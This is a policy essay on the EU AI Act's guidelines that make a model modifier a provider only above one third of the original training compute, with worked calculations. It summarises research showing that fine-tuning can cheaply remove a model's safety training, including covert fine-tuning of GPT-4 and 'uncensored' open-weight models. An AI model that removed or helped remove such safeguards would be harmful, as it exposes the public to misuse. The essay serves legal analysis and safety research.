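# The EU's one-third compute threshold for modified AI models, and the objection that it misses cheap modifications

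## When modifying a model makes someone its provider

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The chapter imposes legal duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name.

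Many people and companies modify models that others built, often by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Under guidance that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 18 July 2025, they usually do not take on a provider's duties. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change to the model is significant, and the indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than one third of the computation that went into training the original. Critics object that far less training is enough to remove a model's safeguards, the trained refusals and other measures that keep people from misusing it.

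### Two tiers of model

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no compute threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), C(2025) 5045 final, provide one. As a rule, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data takes roughly that much compute. If the threshold and the definition give different results, the definition applies. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

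Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep up-to-date technical documentation, which the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, can request. The provider must also give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Those who release a model free of charge under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

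The upper tier consists of models "with systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes such capabilities once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission can also designate a model that falls short of that number. Providers in this tier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will meet it. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission lists the rest of what they owe on top of the ordinary duties:

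- evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing;
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks at Union level;
- tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office;
- protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from any of this. A provider may contest the classification, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for leaving a model out of the tier. A model that refuses every dangerous request therefore belongs in the same tier as an equally capable model that refuses none.

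### From recital 97 to one third

The Act contains very little about people who modify models. Recital 97, part of its explanatory preamble, notes that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". No article specifies when a modification produces a new model, or when the person who made it becomes that model's provider. The Commission tries to answer both questions in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its guidelines.

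The guidelines first define a downstream modifier as an actor who changes a model and is neither its original provider nor acting on that provider's behalf. An earlier draft had the same one-third threshold. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, the July 2025 version added an explicit statement that the threshold applies only to downstream actors. However much the original provider trains its own model further, before or after release, the result is legally the same model with the same provider.

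It is sometimes unclear who modified a model. Several companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface while keeping its parameters on their own servers. The European Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment and says control over the parameters may be an important factor.

In paragraph 61, the Commission then rejects the idea that every modification should create a new provider. It draws on the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. Paragraph 62 adapts this approach to AI models, so that a downstream modifier becomes a provider only when the modified model differs significantly from the original in its "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Because the wording uses "or", a significant change in systemic risk is enough by itself, even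 if the model is no more capable than before.

Paragraph 63 supplies the number. An "indicative criterion" for when a modifier has become a provider is that

modification compute > ⅓ × training compute of the original model.

The Commission chose a ratio over a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The later dispute is partly about how much flexibility the word "indicative" allows. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says more bluntly than in the guidelines that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and that most fine-tuning does not make someone a provider.

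A modifier may not know how much compute the original took. Model developers do not always publish the figure, and the Act does not clearly entitle a modifier to it. Computational resources belong in the documentation for the AI Office, while the Commission's description of the documents for downstream companies covers architecture, parameters and training data, with no mention of compute. Paragraph 64 deals with this. If the modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it either, a fixed threshold takes its place:

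- a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original is a model with systemic risk;
- a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22, if it is any other general-purpose model.

This substitute is stricter than the ordinary rule in nearly every case, because it treats the original model as if it had only just reached its tier. If a lower-tier model was trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, the substitute lowers the threshold by a factor of almost one hundred. The exception is a model that the Commission has designated as carrying systemic risk even though its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP. A modifier who does not know that model's compute gets a higher threshold than one who does.

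### What the new provider owes

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on a provider's duties only for the modification itself (Recital 109). Paragraph 68 applies this limit to each of the ordinary duties. The documentation need only describe what the modifier changed, and the copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data used for the change. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative (paragraph 69).

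The modifier has more duties if the original was a model with systemic risk. Under paragraph 70, the European Commission presumes that the modified model is just as capable, so it too is a model with systemic risk. Under paragraph 71, the modifier must then meet the duties for such models, starting with a notification that states the compute used, to two significant figures, and how the modifier estimated it. The guidelines explicitly limit the documentation, copyright and training summary duties to the modification, but they do not repeat that limit for risk assessment and mitigation. The omission is probably deliberate, as it is hard to see how anyone could test the risks of a change separately from the model that contains it. In practice, a company that exceeds the one-third threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk would have to evaluate the whole modified model.

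### What counts towards the third

Annex A.1 of the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, meaning the training steps themselves. For a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative amount, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

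The two definitions differ on synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for use in training. Under the cumulative definition, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. The narrower definition excludes that compute because it does not directly update any parameters.

Even the cumulative definition leaves out a good deal of compute. The European Commission excludes compute used for evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and research that produces only knowledge. It also excludes compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training, and parent models in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs. The last exclusion matters for modification because a modifier can train a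 weaker model on the outputs of a much stronger one without counting the compute used to train the stronger model.

It is less clear how the threshold applies to merged models. If a developer merges the parameters of several models, the annex adds the compute used to develop all of them to the cumulative total. But it does not explain how to apply this rule when the merge is itself the modification, and the guidelines contain no example that settles the question. On one reading, the second model's training counts as part of the modification, so someone who merges two large models could cross the one-third threshold with almost no new computation. On another, only the small amount of compute used to merge them counts.

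The same rule can bring a modified model under the presumption of systemic risk when the original was just below the threshold. If the compute used to produce existing parameters counts towards the total of a model built on them, a modifier who adds a third to an original of more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP brings the total above the threshold of 10^25.

### A worked example

For many language models there is a simple estimate of training compute, which the guidelines give in Annex A.2:

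C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are word fragments. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are needed to run the text through the model and about four to work out how each parameter should change. The formula fits large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model well inside the upper tier. The one-third threshold is therefore 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each further token of training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, so a modifier reaches the threshold after 5 trillion tokens.

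A fine-tune on 10 million tokens, a fair amount of text, takes 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the one-third threshold is 500,000 times higher. In one of its estimates, the Commission assumes that an H100, a common AI chip, runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip would finish the fine-tune in under 14 hours, while reaching the threshold would take a thousand chips about nine months.

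The number of parameters makes no difference to how much text it takes to reach the line. If the modifier trains all the parameters, as in full fine-tuning, the condition is

6 × P × D(modification) > ⅓ × 6 × P × D(original),

and 6 × P cancels on both sides. What remains is D(modification) > ⅓ × D(original). For full fine-tuning, then, the one-third criterion is a rule about data: the modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. Cheaper methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need fewer operations per token, so with them the line lies further off still. The table sets the large model beside one with 8 billion parameters and the same training data.

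| | 400 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original training, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| One-third line | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Tokens needed to reach it | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Line if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Tokens needed to reach that | 1.4 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
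| Fine-tune on 10 million tokens | 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP |

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute, the threshold for the large model falls from 1.2 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 3.6. That could matter to a company doing very heavy retraining, but not to the person with 10 million tokens, who is still short by a factor of more than 100,000. The 30 per cent error that the guidelines allow in estimates makes no difference to that person either, because it would only move the 5-trillion-token threshold to between 3.5 and 6.5 trillion.

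### Legal standing

The guidelines are not binding on providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the European Commission says that each case will need its own assessment. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said that it will base enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines. A modifier who stays under the one-third threshold therefore has good reason to expect no enforcement action, though the Court could interpret the Act differently.

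There has been some confusion over whether a newer version of the guidelines exists. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client note of 30 July 2026, dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The European Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025 instead. The client note cites the 10^23 threshold from the 2025 guidelines, so its first date most likely has the wrong year. In August 2026 the Swedish version of the Commission's page still offered the same documents, with no sign of a revision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explained at the time that the text was formally a draft, which the Commission would adopt once translations were ready, and this may have added to the confusion.

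The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it amends only Article 56(6), which covers how the Commission assesses codes of practice, the voluntary codes that providers can use to show they meet their duties. It leaves the two tiers, the duties, the fines and the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

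The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out staggered dates for the duties and their enforcement. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

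## Why the Commission chose a share of compute

The Commission first proposed fixed compute thresholds for modified models, in a month-long public consultation that the AI Office opened on 22 April 2025. Anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model would have taken on the ordinary duties. The upper-tier duties would have applied to anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model with systemic risk. Each figure was a third of a legal threshold: 10^22 FLOP, where the AI Office then planned to draw the line for general-purpose models, and 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk. In July the Commission raised the lower threshold to 10^23 FLOP and set the modification threshold at a third of the original model's compute. Only the fraction stayed the same, although Orrick describes the modification threshold as unchanged.

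### Equal treatment of large and small models

In paragraph 66 of the guidelines, the European Commission justifies the ratio as equal treatment. The same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so people who modify large models would reach a fixed threshold much sooner. In the worked example, 3 × 10^21 FLOP is enough to fully fine-tune the 400-billion-parameter model on 1.25 billion tokens, or the 8-billion-parameter model on 62.5 billion. A ratio removes that difference, and the Commission adds that the lower threshold for small models should therefore not discourage people from modifying them.

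| | 8 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| April proposal, ordinary duties | 3 × 10^21 FLOP (62.5 billion tokens) | 3 × 10^21 FLOP (1.25 billion tokens) |
| April proposal, systemic-risk duties | not applicable | 3 × 10^24 FLOP (1.25 trillion tokens) |
| July guidelines | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP (5 trillion tokens) | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP (5 trillion tokens) |

The change also made the test far more lenient. For the ordinary duties, the threshold rose by a factor of 80 for the small model and 4,000 for the large one. Equal treatment cannot justify the increase, because any fixed share, whether one per cent or a third, treats models of different sizes alike.

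The July section on modifiers also omits a second rule from April, which covered models just short of the upper tier. Under that rule, a modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original training and the modification together came to more than 10^25 FLOP and the modifier could be expected to know the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the risks of such a model, since its original provider had no duty to. An unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, called for the rule's removal. Its objections were that a small company could incur the heaviest duties through a trivial change, and that modifiers might skip minor safety improvements to stay under the threshold. Someone who takes a model from 9.9 × 10^24 to 1.01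 × 10^25 FLOP uses far less than a third of the original compute, so the case that worried the AI Office now falls outside the criterion.

### One number instead of a list of capabilities

The European Commission's reasons for using compute are mainly practical. Many companies have to work out whether they are providers, so the Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check", and it thought a precise list of capabilities would be unworkable. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure, which is fairly easy to estimate. In paragraph 16, the Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller actors could use. That paragraph is about deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but the Commission also applies compute to modifications, without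 separately showing that it is a good measure of how much a model has changed.

The case for compute is strongest when it is used as a first filter for whole models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Heim later co-wrote a study with the same main title for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). That study still calls compute the best proxy available, but finds that it tracks capabilities less closely after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

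Several of their examples involve modest amounts of compute. In one, fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent of the original training compute. In another, the developers of Tülu 405B used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original compute, to train it to prefer better answers. Its average score across tests rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can greatly improve particular capabilities that matter for systemic risk.

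The clearest example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step before answering. Its developer used about 20 per cent of the model's total compute on the later training that taught it to do this, and the gains were disproportionately large. That is about a quarter of the compute used to train the base model, so another company that did the same later training on that base model would have stayed below the one-third threshold.

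Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) make a broader criticism in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, published in November 2025 by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. They argue that a simple proxy diverts effort from studying models to calculating compute, and gives companies a reason to game the calculation. They also think the proxy is getting worse, because developers increasingly improve models through distillation, fine-tuning on carefully chosen data, and combinations of small specialised models, none of which needs as much compute as earlier methods did. A small model distilled from a large one may inherit its risks and still fall below the threshold.

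Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, and both have an interest in how the EU regulates AI. The technical point does not depend on who supported the project, and it agrees with the figures from the Joint Research Centre's study. But Meyers and colleagues are mostly concerned with the thresholds for classifying whole models. They note only that the one-third criterion requires someone to be able to identify the modification and verify its compute. Their suggested alternative, the number of users, would not help much here, because it measures a model's reach rather than how much someone has changed it.

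Modifiers have a more immediate problem when they do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. AFME, a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, complains in its *Consultation Response* (2025) that a compute threshold leaves modifiers dependent on what model providers choose to tell them. The fixed thresholds in the April proposal mostly avoided this problem, because a modifier needed to know only its own compute and the original model's tier. The ratio made the problem worse, and the Commission's fallback for when the original compute is unknown is in effect the April test with a higher general-purpose threshold.

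FIZ Karlsruhe, a non-profit German research institute, rejected compute both for classifying models and for measuring modifications. Its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025) compares the approach to judging a plastic product by how long the manufacturer heated the plastic rather than by whether the product has a sharp edge. For classifying models, the institute proposed that providers assess the risks of use themselves, or that regulators rely on the benchmarks developers already use to advertise their models. If the Commission kept compute as a measure, the institute wanted a lower and an upper threshold, with case-by-case assessment in between.

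### New data

The European Commission also justifies the threshold by the duties it triggers. In paragraph 65, it expects a modification above the threshold to have used a significant amount of data, which makes a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content worth requiring. It also expects the model to have changed enough that authorities and downstream companies need new documentation.

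For full fine-tuning, where the threshold amounts to a rule about data, the point is sound, but it justifies imposing duties above the threshold better than it justifies having none below. Someone who trains the 400-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens of newly collected text falls below the threshold, because the original developer used 15 trillion, and so need not summarise any of the new text. The people who wrote that text have just as much interest in a summary regardless of how much data the original developer used. They care about the absolute quantity of new data, so April's fixed threshold suited them better than a ratio does.

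A large amount of compute does not always mean much new data. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating a move took about 500 times as much compute as training on it. Since the cumulative definition counts compute spent on generating data, someone who used a similar method to modify a model with systemic risk could cross the threshold with almost no outside data.

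### Sparing most fine-tuners

The European Commission also says its "high threshold" supports innovation by letting the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen made a similar point when the guidelines came out, saying that legal certainty would help companies of all sizes "to innovate with confidence" (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*).

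A low threshold could affect a great many people. FIZ Karlsruhe declined to estimate how many models the rules would cover, because fine-tuning is easy and a single entry on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face can represent many adapted variants.

Industry respondents wanted even more leeway. AFME asked the Commission to treat fine-tuning as business as usual unless it significantly widened the range of tasks a model can perform or the types of input and output it supports. AFME still agreed that compute was the best measure of modification, although it had denied that compute was the best measure of capabilities.

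*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* accepted compute as the measure for now, but asked for an optional test based on capabilities. A modified model that scored no higher than the original in most categories of advanced benchmarks would be considered to have shown no significant change in systemic risk. A model that no longer refused harmful requests but had gained no new abilities would pass the test as worded.

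The argument from burden is stronger for the systemic-risk duties than for the ordinary ones. Because the ordinary duties are limited to the modification, a lower threshold would place a fairly small burden on most modifiers. The systemic-risk duties can require evaluating an entire advanced model, which is expensive. The AI Office stated explicitly in April that these duties would not be limited to the modification and that the modifier would have to do a new risk assessment. Its proposal set a low threshold for the ordinary duties and a much higher one for the systemic-risk duties, but the Commission adopted a single ratio for both.

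### A criterion for later

The European Commission acknowledges in paragraph 67 that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expects it to cover more modifiers as they use more compute.

The AI Office had made the same prediction about the fixed thresholds, where it was much more likely to come true. If the compute used for modifications keeps growing, it will eventually pass any fixed amount. To pass a ratio, it has to grow faster than the training compute of the original models. According to Erben and colleagues, training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. DeepSeek-R1 suggests that later training is taking up a larger share of the total, but its developer was training its own model, which the criterion does not cover. So the number of modifiers above the one-third threshold may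 well stay small.

In April the AI Office also assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk, and it asked respondents for counterexamples below the proposed compute threshold. FIZ Karlsruhe named fine-tuning a model for disinformation. Elsewhere in its response, it pointed to the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, which have had their built-in restrictions removed. The Commission dropped the assumption from its July guidelines but kept compute as the only indicator it spells out. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that other factors could also indicate a significant change.

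### Where one third comes from

The Commission has published no experiment or calculation to support the figure of one third. In the guidelines, it relies on an "expectation" that a model modified with this much compute will have changed significantly. It kept the same fraction when it replaced fixed thresholds with a ratio, even though this raised the threshold 4,000-fold in the example above, which suggests that the fraction is a convention rather than a measured value.

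The research that might have supplied evidence does not contain the number. The European Commission (2025) says that a series of expert studies for its Joint Research Centre informed the guidelines. One of them addresses exactly this question. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, set no threshold and consider the choice mostly a matter of policy. They would prefer to measure the change in behaviour directly, by scoring the original and the altered model in four cognitive domains and adding up the differences:

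d = Σ |C(original, i) − C(altered, i)|

Here C is a model's score in domain i. They chose a simple sum because it can track successive modifications. If each one moves the scores in the same direction, the separate distances add up to the total. The compute criterion is less clear because, as Orrick observes, the Commission does not specify whether a modifier's successive changes count together towards the one-third threshold.

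Pacchiardi and colleagues list compute, cost, and the amount and variety of data among several simpler proxies. They conclude that any such proxy needs testing first. Researchers would apply a modification method at different strengths to several models, measure how much the scores change, and set a threshold only if the proxy predicts the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the relationship between the proxy and the scores to vary with the method, because some kinds of fine-tuning achieve more per unit of compute than others. It also depends on the direction of the change, since adding skills or knowledge is much harder than removing them.

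The measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer can miss a change in risk, because a modification can change a model's propensities without changing its capabilities. They suggest adding propensities to the comparison but leave that to future work.

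## The objection that removing safeguards is cheap

Critics say that a modifier can make a model far more dangerous without using much compute. Endal, Vcric and colleagues, compliance professionals who run or advise businesses that use AI, made a general version of this objection in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (November 2025). They thought the one-third threshold might suit some modifications, such as fine-tuning, but not others that change a model's behaviour and risks with little computation. They say that respondents to the consultation had pointed out the threshold's limitations and that the AI Office had acknowledged them.

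Endal and colleagues mention safeguards only in passing. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had been more direct in March 2025, before the guidelines existed. Their paper, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compares criteria that a regulator could use to decide which modifiers to cover. It says that a compute threshold would miss small amounts of fine-tuning to remove safeguards, and that thresholds based on cost or the quantity of data have the same drawback.

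Applied to the guidelines, the objection has three premises:

1. A modifier can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the original training compute.
2. Removing them significantly changes the model's systemic risk.
3. The Commission will not treat the person who does it as the model's provider.

If these premises are true, the criterion misses changes that the significant-change test was written to catch. The first two are enough to show that the criterion and the test can give different results, and the third determines whether the difference matters in practice.

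### How little compute it takes

Evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply goes back to 2023, when Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the data were harmless and the modifier meant no harm. This happened both with downloadable models and with models that customers could fine-tune only through a company's interface. Williams and colleagues cite this study alongside others in which researchers undid safety training at fairly low cost and left the model's capabilities largely intact. In another study, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface until it acted on harmful instructions.

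The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify on their own hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from these models, and that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed are already on Hugging Face, and that making one takes little expertise or money. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center in July 2026, describes a pilot test that found almost no guardrails left on such versions.

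Developers have had some success in making safeguards harder to remove. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered the training data, and the resulting models appeared to withstand more adversarial fine-tuning than the researchers knew of in any earlier study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts filtering at about ten times as effective as defences added after training, though filtering may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI used some of these techniques in its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that versions fine-tuned for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

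It is hard to judge how far such results generalise. Earlier studies used different attacks and measures, so *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described defences for open-weight models as less well studied than those for closed ones. It reported that recent methods had stopped models from learning harmful behaviour from a few examples, which is a modest standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says researchers cannot yet rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

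The premise does not need precise estimates, because the gap between fine-tuning and pre-training compute is so large. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Those figures cover all kinds of fine-tuning. Removing safeguards probably falls towards the lower end, since it suppresses a behaviour and need not teach the model anything new.

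For the 400-billion-parameter model in the worked example, 0.01 per cent of the original compute is 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train on 1.5 billion tokens. The one-third threshold is more than 3,000 times higher.

| Modification of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens | Share of original compute | Tokens | Share of the one-third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on 10 million tokens | 0.00007% | 10 million | 1/500,000 |
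| Cheap fine-tuning | 0.01% | 1.5 billion | about 1/3,300 |
| Usual upper limit for fine-tuning | 1% | 150 billion | about 1/33 |
| The same, made ten times as expensive | 10% | 1.5 trillion | about 1/3 |
| One-third threshold | 33% | 5 trillion | 1 |

Even if a defence made the most compute-intensive of these fine-tunes take ten times as much compute, the modifier would still be well under the threshold. So the first premise is sound, and it would still hold after considerable progress on tamper resistance.

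But if filtering the training data kept a model from learning the dangerous material, removing its refusals reveals little, and an attacker has to teach it the missing knowledge. Doing so changes the model's capabilities, which the significant-change test lists separately from systemic risk.

### Whether the systemic risk changes

The second premise depends on what "systemic risk" means, and the Act's definition supports two readings. Article 3(65) defines the term as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

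On one reading, systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities, whether or not safeguards restrain them. This fits paragraph 40 of the guidelines, under which safeguards cannot take a model out of the upper tier because, the European Commission reasons, the model "still poses systemic risks" with them in place. In answers published by its AI Act Service Desk, the Commission explains that a provider may contest the classification if its model would present no systemic risk even without safety measures. On this reading, removing safeguards does not raise the systemic risk, because the model's capabilities stay the same, and so the one-third criterion misses nothing. Paragraph 40 looks strict towards original providers, but read this way it also helps people who remove the safeguards those providers added.

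On the other reading, systemic risk is the harm to expect from the model with whatever safeguards it has. A capable model that reliably refuses to help with an attack poses much less systemic risk than the same model without the refusals. This reading is closer to how people usually talk about risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* uses the term this way when it describes modifications that bypass safeguards as "posing systemic risks".

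Critics need the second reading, based on expected harm, and a defender of the threshold needs the first, based on capabilities, but both have problems. If expected harm were the measure throughout the Act, a company with good safeguards could argue that its model doesn't belong in the upper tier, which few of the critics would want. If capabilities were the measure throughout, it would be hard to see why paragraph 62 lists systemic risk as a separate ground after "generality" and "capabilities". A defender could answer that reach is also part of the definition, since a modification that let a model run on a laptop might spread its risks more widely without making it more capable.

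On balance, the guidelines fit the critics' reading better, at least for modifications. Paragraph 40 is about whether a model belongs in the upper tier, while paragraph 62 is about how much a model has changed, and a risk that was already present can still grow. The Service Desk answer also supports this reading, because the European Commission describes a model with mitigations as presenting "(acceptable) systemic risk". If safeguards make the risk acceptable, removing them can make it unacceptable, and it would be odd to call that change insignificant.

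The Commission has a better reply than the capabilities reading. Paragraph 65 justifies the upper-tier duties on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change systemic risk. A provider can easily foresee, however, that someone will remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Recital 110 of the Act lists the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk, and an open-weight model has that potential from the day of release. On this view, the original provider should already have assessed the risk of the model without its safeguards, so the person who removes them adds nothing new to that assessment. The reply is weaker for a closed model, whose provider may have had good reason to expect the safeguards to hold.

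On either reading, the premise applies only to the upper tier, because a model without high-impact capabilities by definition has no systemic risk to change. Stripping the safeguards from the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example therefore doesn't change systemic risk. The same is probably true of many of the uncensored models on Hugging Face, but the premise can still apply to some open-weight models. For example, the model that Tülu 405B was built on took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on the Joint Research Centre's figures.

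How much the harm increases is also uncertain. In March 2025 Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. Their clearest example was modified image generators, which have made deepfakes more realistic. Removing refusals exposes only the capabilities a model already has, as OpenAI's result for gpt-oss illustrates. The expected harm rises most for the most capable models, which the upper-tier duties cover.

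### How firm the threshold is

The third premise depends on how the word "indicative" is read. If the one-third threshold only indicates a significant change, and each case needs its own assessment, the European Commission can still treat someone who used almost no compute as a provider.

Lawyers have generally read the text this way. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, calls significant change the "core materiality test" and the threshold a rule of thumb. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, says a change is presumed significant above one third, though each case is still assessed individually.

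Paragraph 20 gives this reading some support. It concerns the threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, which the Commission also calls an "indicative criterion", and it allows exceptions both above and below that threshold. If the phrase means the same thing in both places, a modifier that uses less than one third of the original model's training compute can still be a provider.

But the section on modifiers has no equivalent of paragraph 20 and spells out no exceptions to its threshold. In its answers about the guidelines, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The trade news site The Stack likewise reported, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that the rules would cover modifiers only if they exceeded that amount.

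Two footnotes in the guidelines suggest more strongly that the drafters did not have in mind someone who removes safeguards with little compute. Under these footnotes, a provider must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk only if the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, or if it is a modification of such a model that passes the threshold for modifiers. A person who strips the safeguards from an upper-tier model using 0.01 per cent of its original compute therefore has nothing to notify. If the Commission later looked at the case and decided that this person was the provider, paragraph 70 would give them the full upper-tier duties for a model they had never had to report.

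The flexible reading is still the better interpretation, because the published answers are a summary and should not override the document they summarise. But "specifically when" is probably the safer guide to what the Commission will do, since it has repeatedly told most fine-tuners that they have nothing to worry about. A modifier who relied on that assurance and was then fined would have a fair complaint.

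Endal and colleagues leave open whether a low-compute change with a large effect on risk alters anyone's duties, and they suggest two approaches for businesses. A cautious business would assume that any adaptation might make it a provider, and would document it. A more pragmatic one would assume that it had become a provider only if it passed the compute threshold or clearly altered the model's behaviour, generality or risk profile. Even the pragmatic approach would cover someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards. In March 2026, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* still listed how much change creates a new general-purpose model among the Act's unresolved questions.

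The second and third premises are in tension. The more clearly paragraph 62 covers the removal of safeguards, the stronger the Commission's basis for acting against it, regardless of how much compute was used. A critic who wins the argument about systemic risk therefore also gives the Commission a way to answer the objection. The critic can still say that the compute criterion does not identify these cases, and that a modifier who checks only the compute threshold will conclude that no duties apply.

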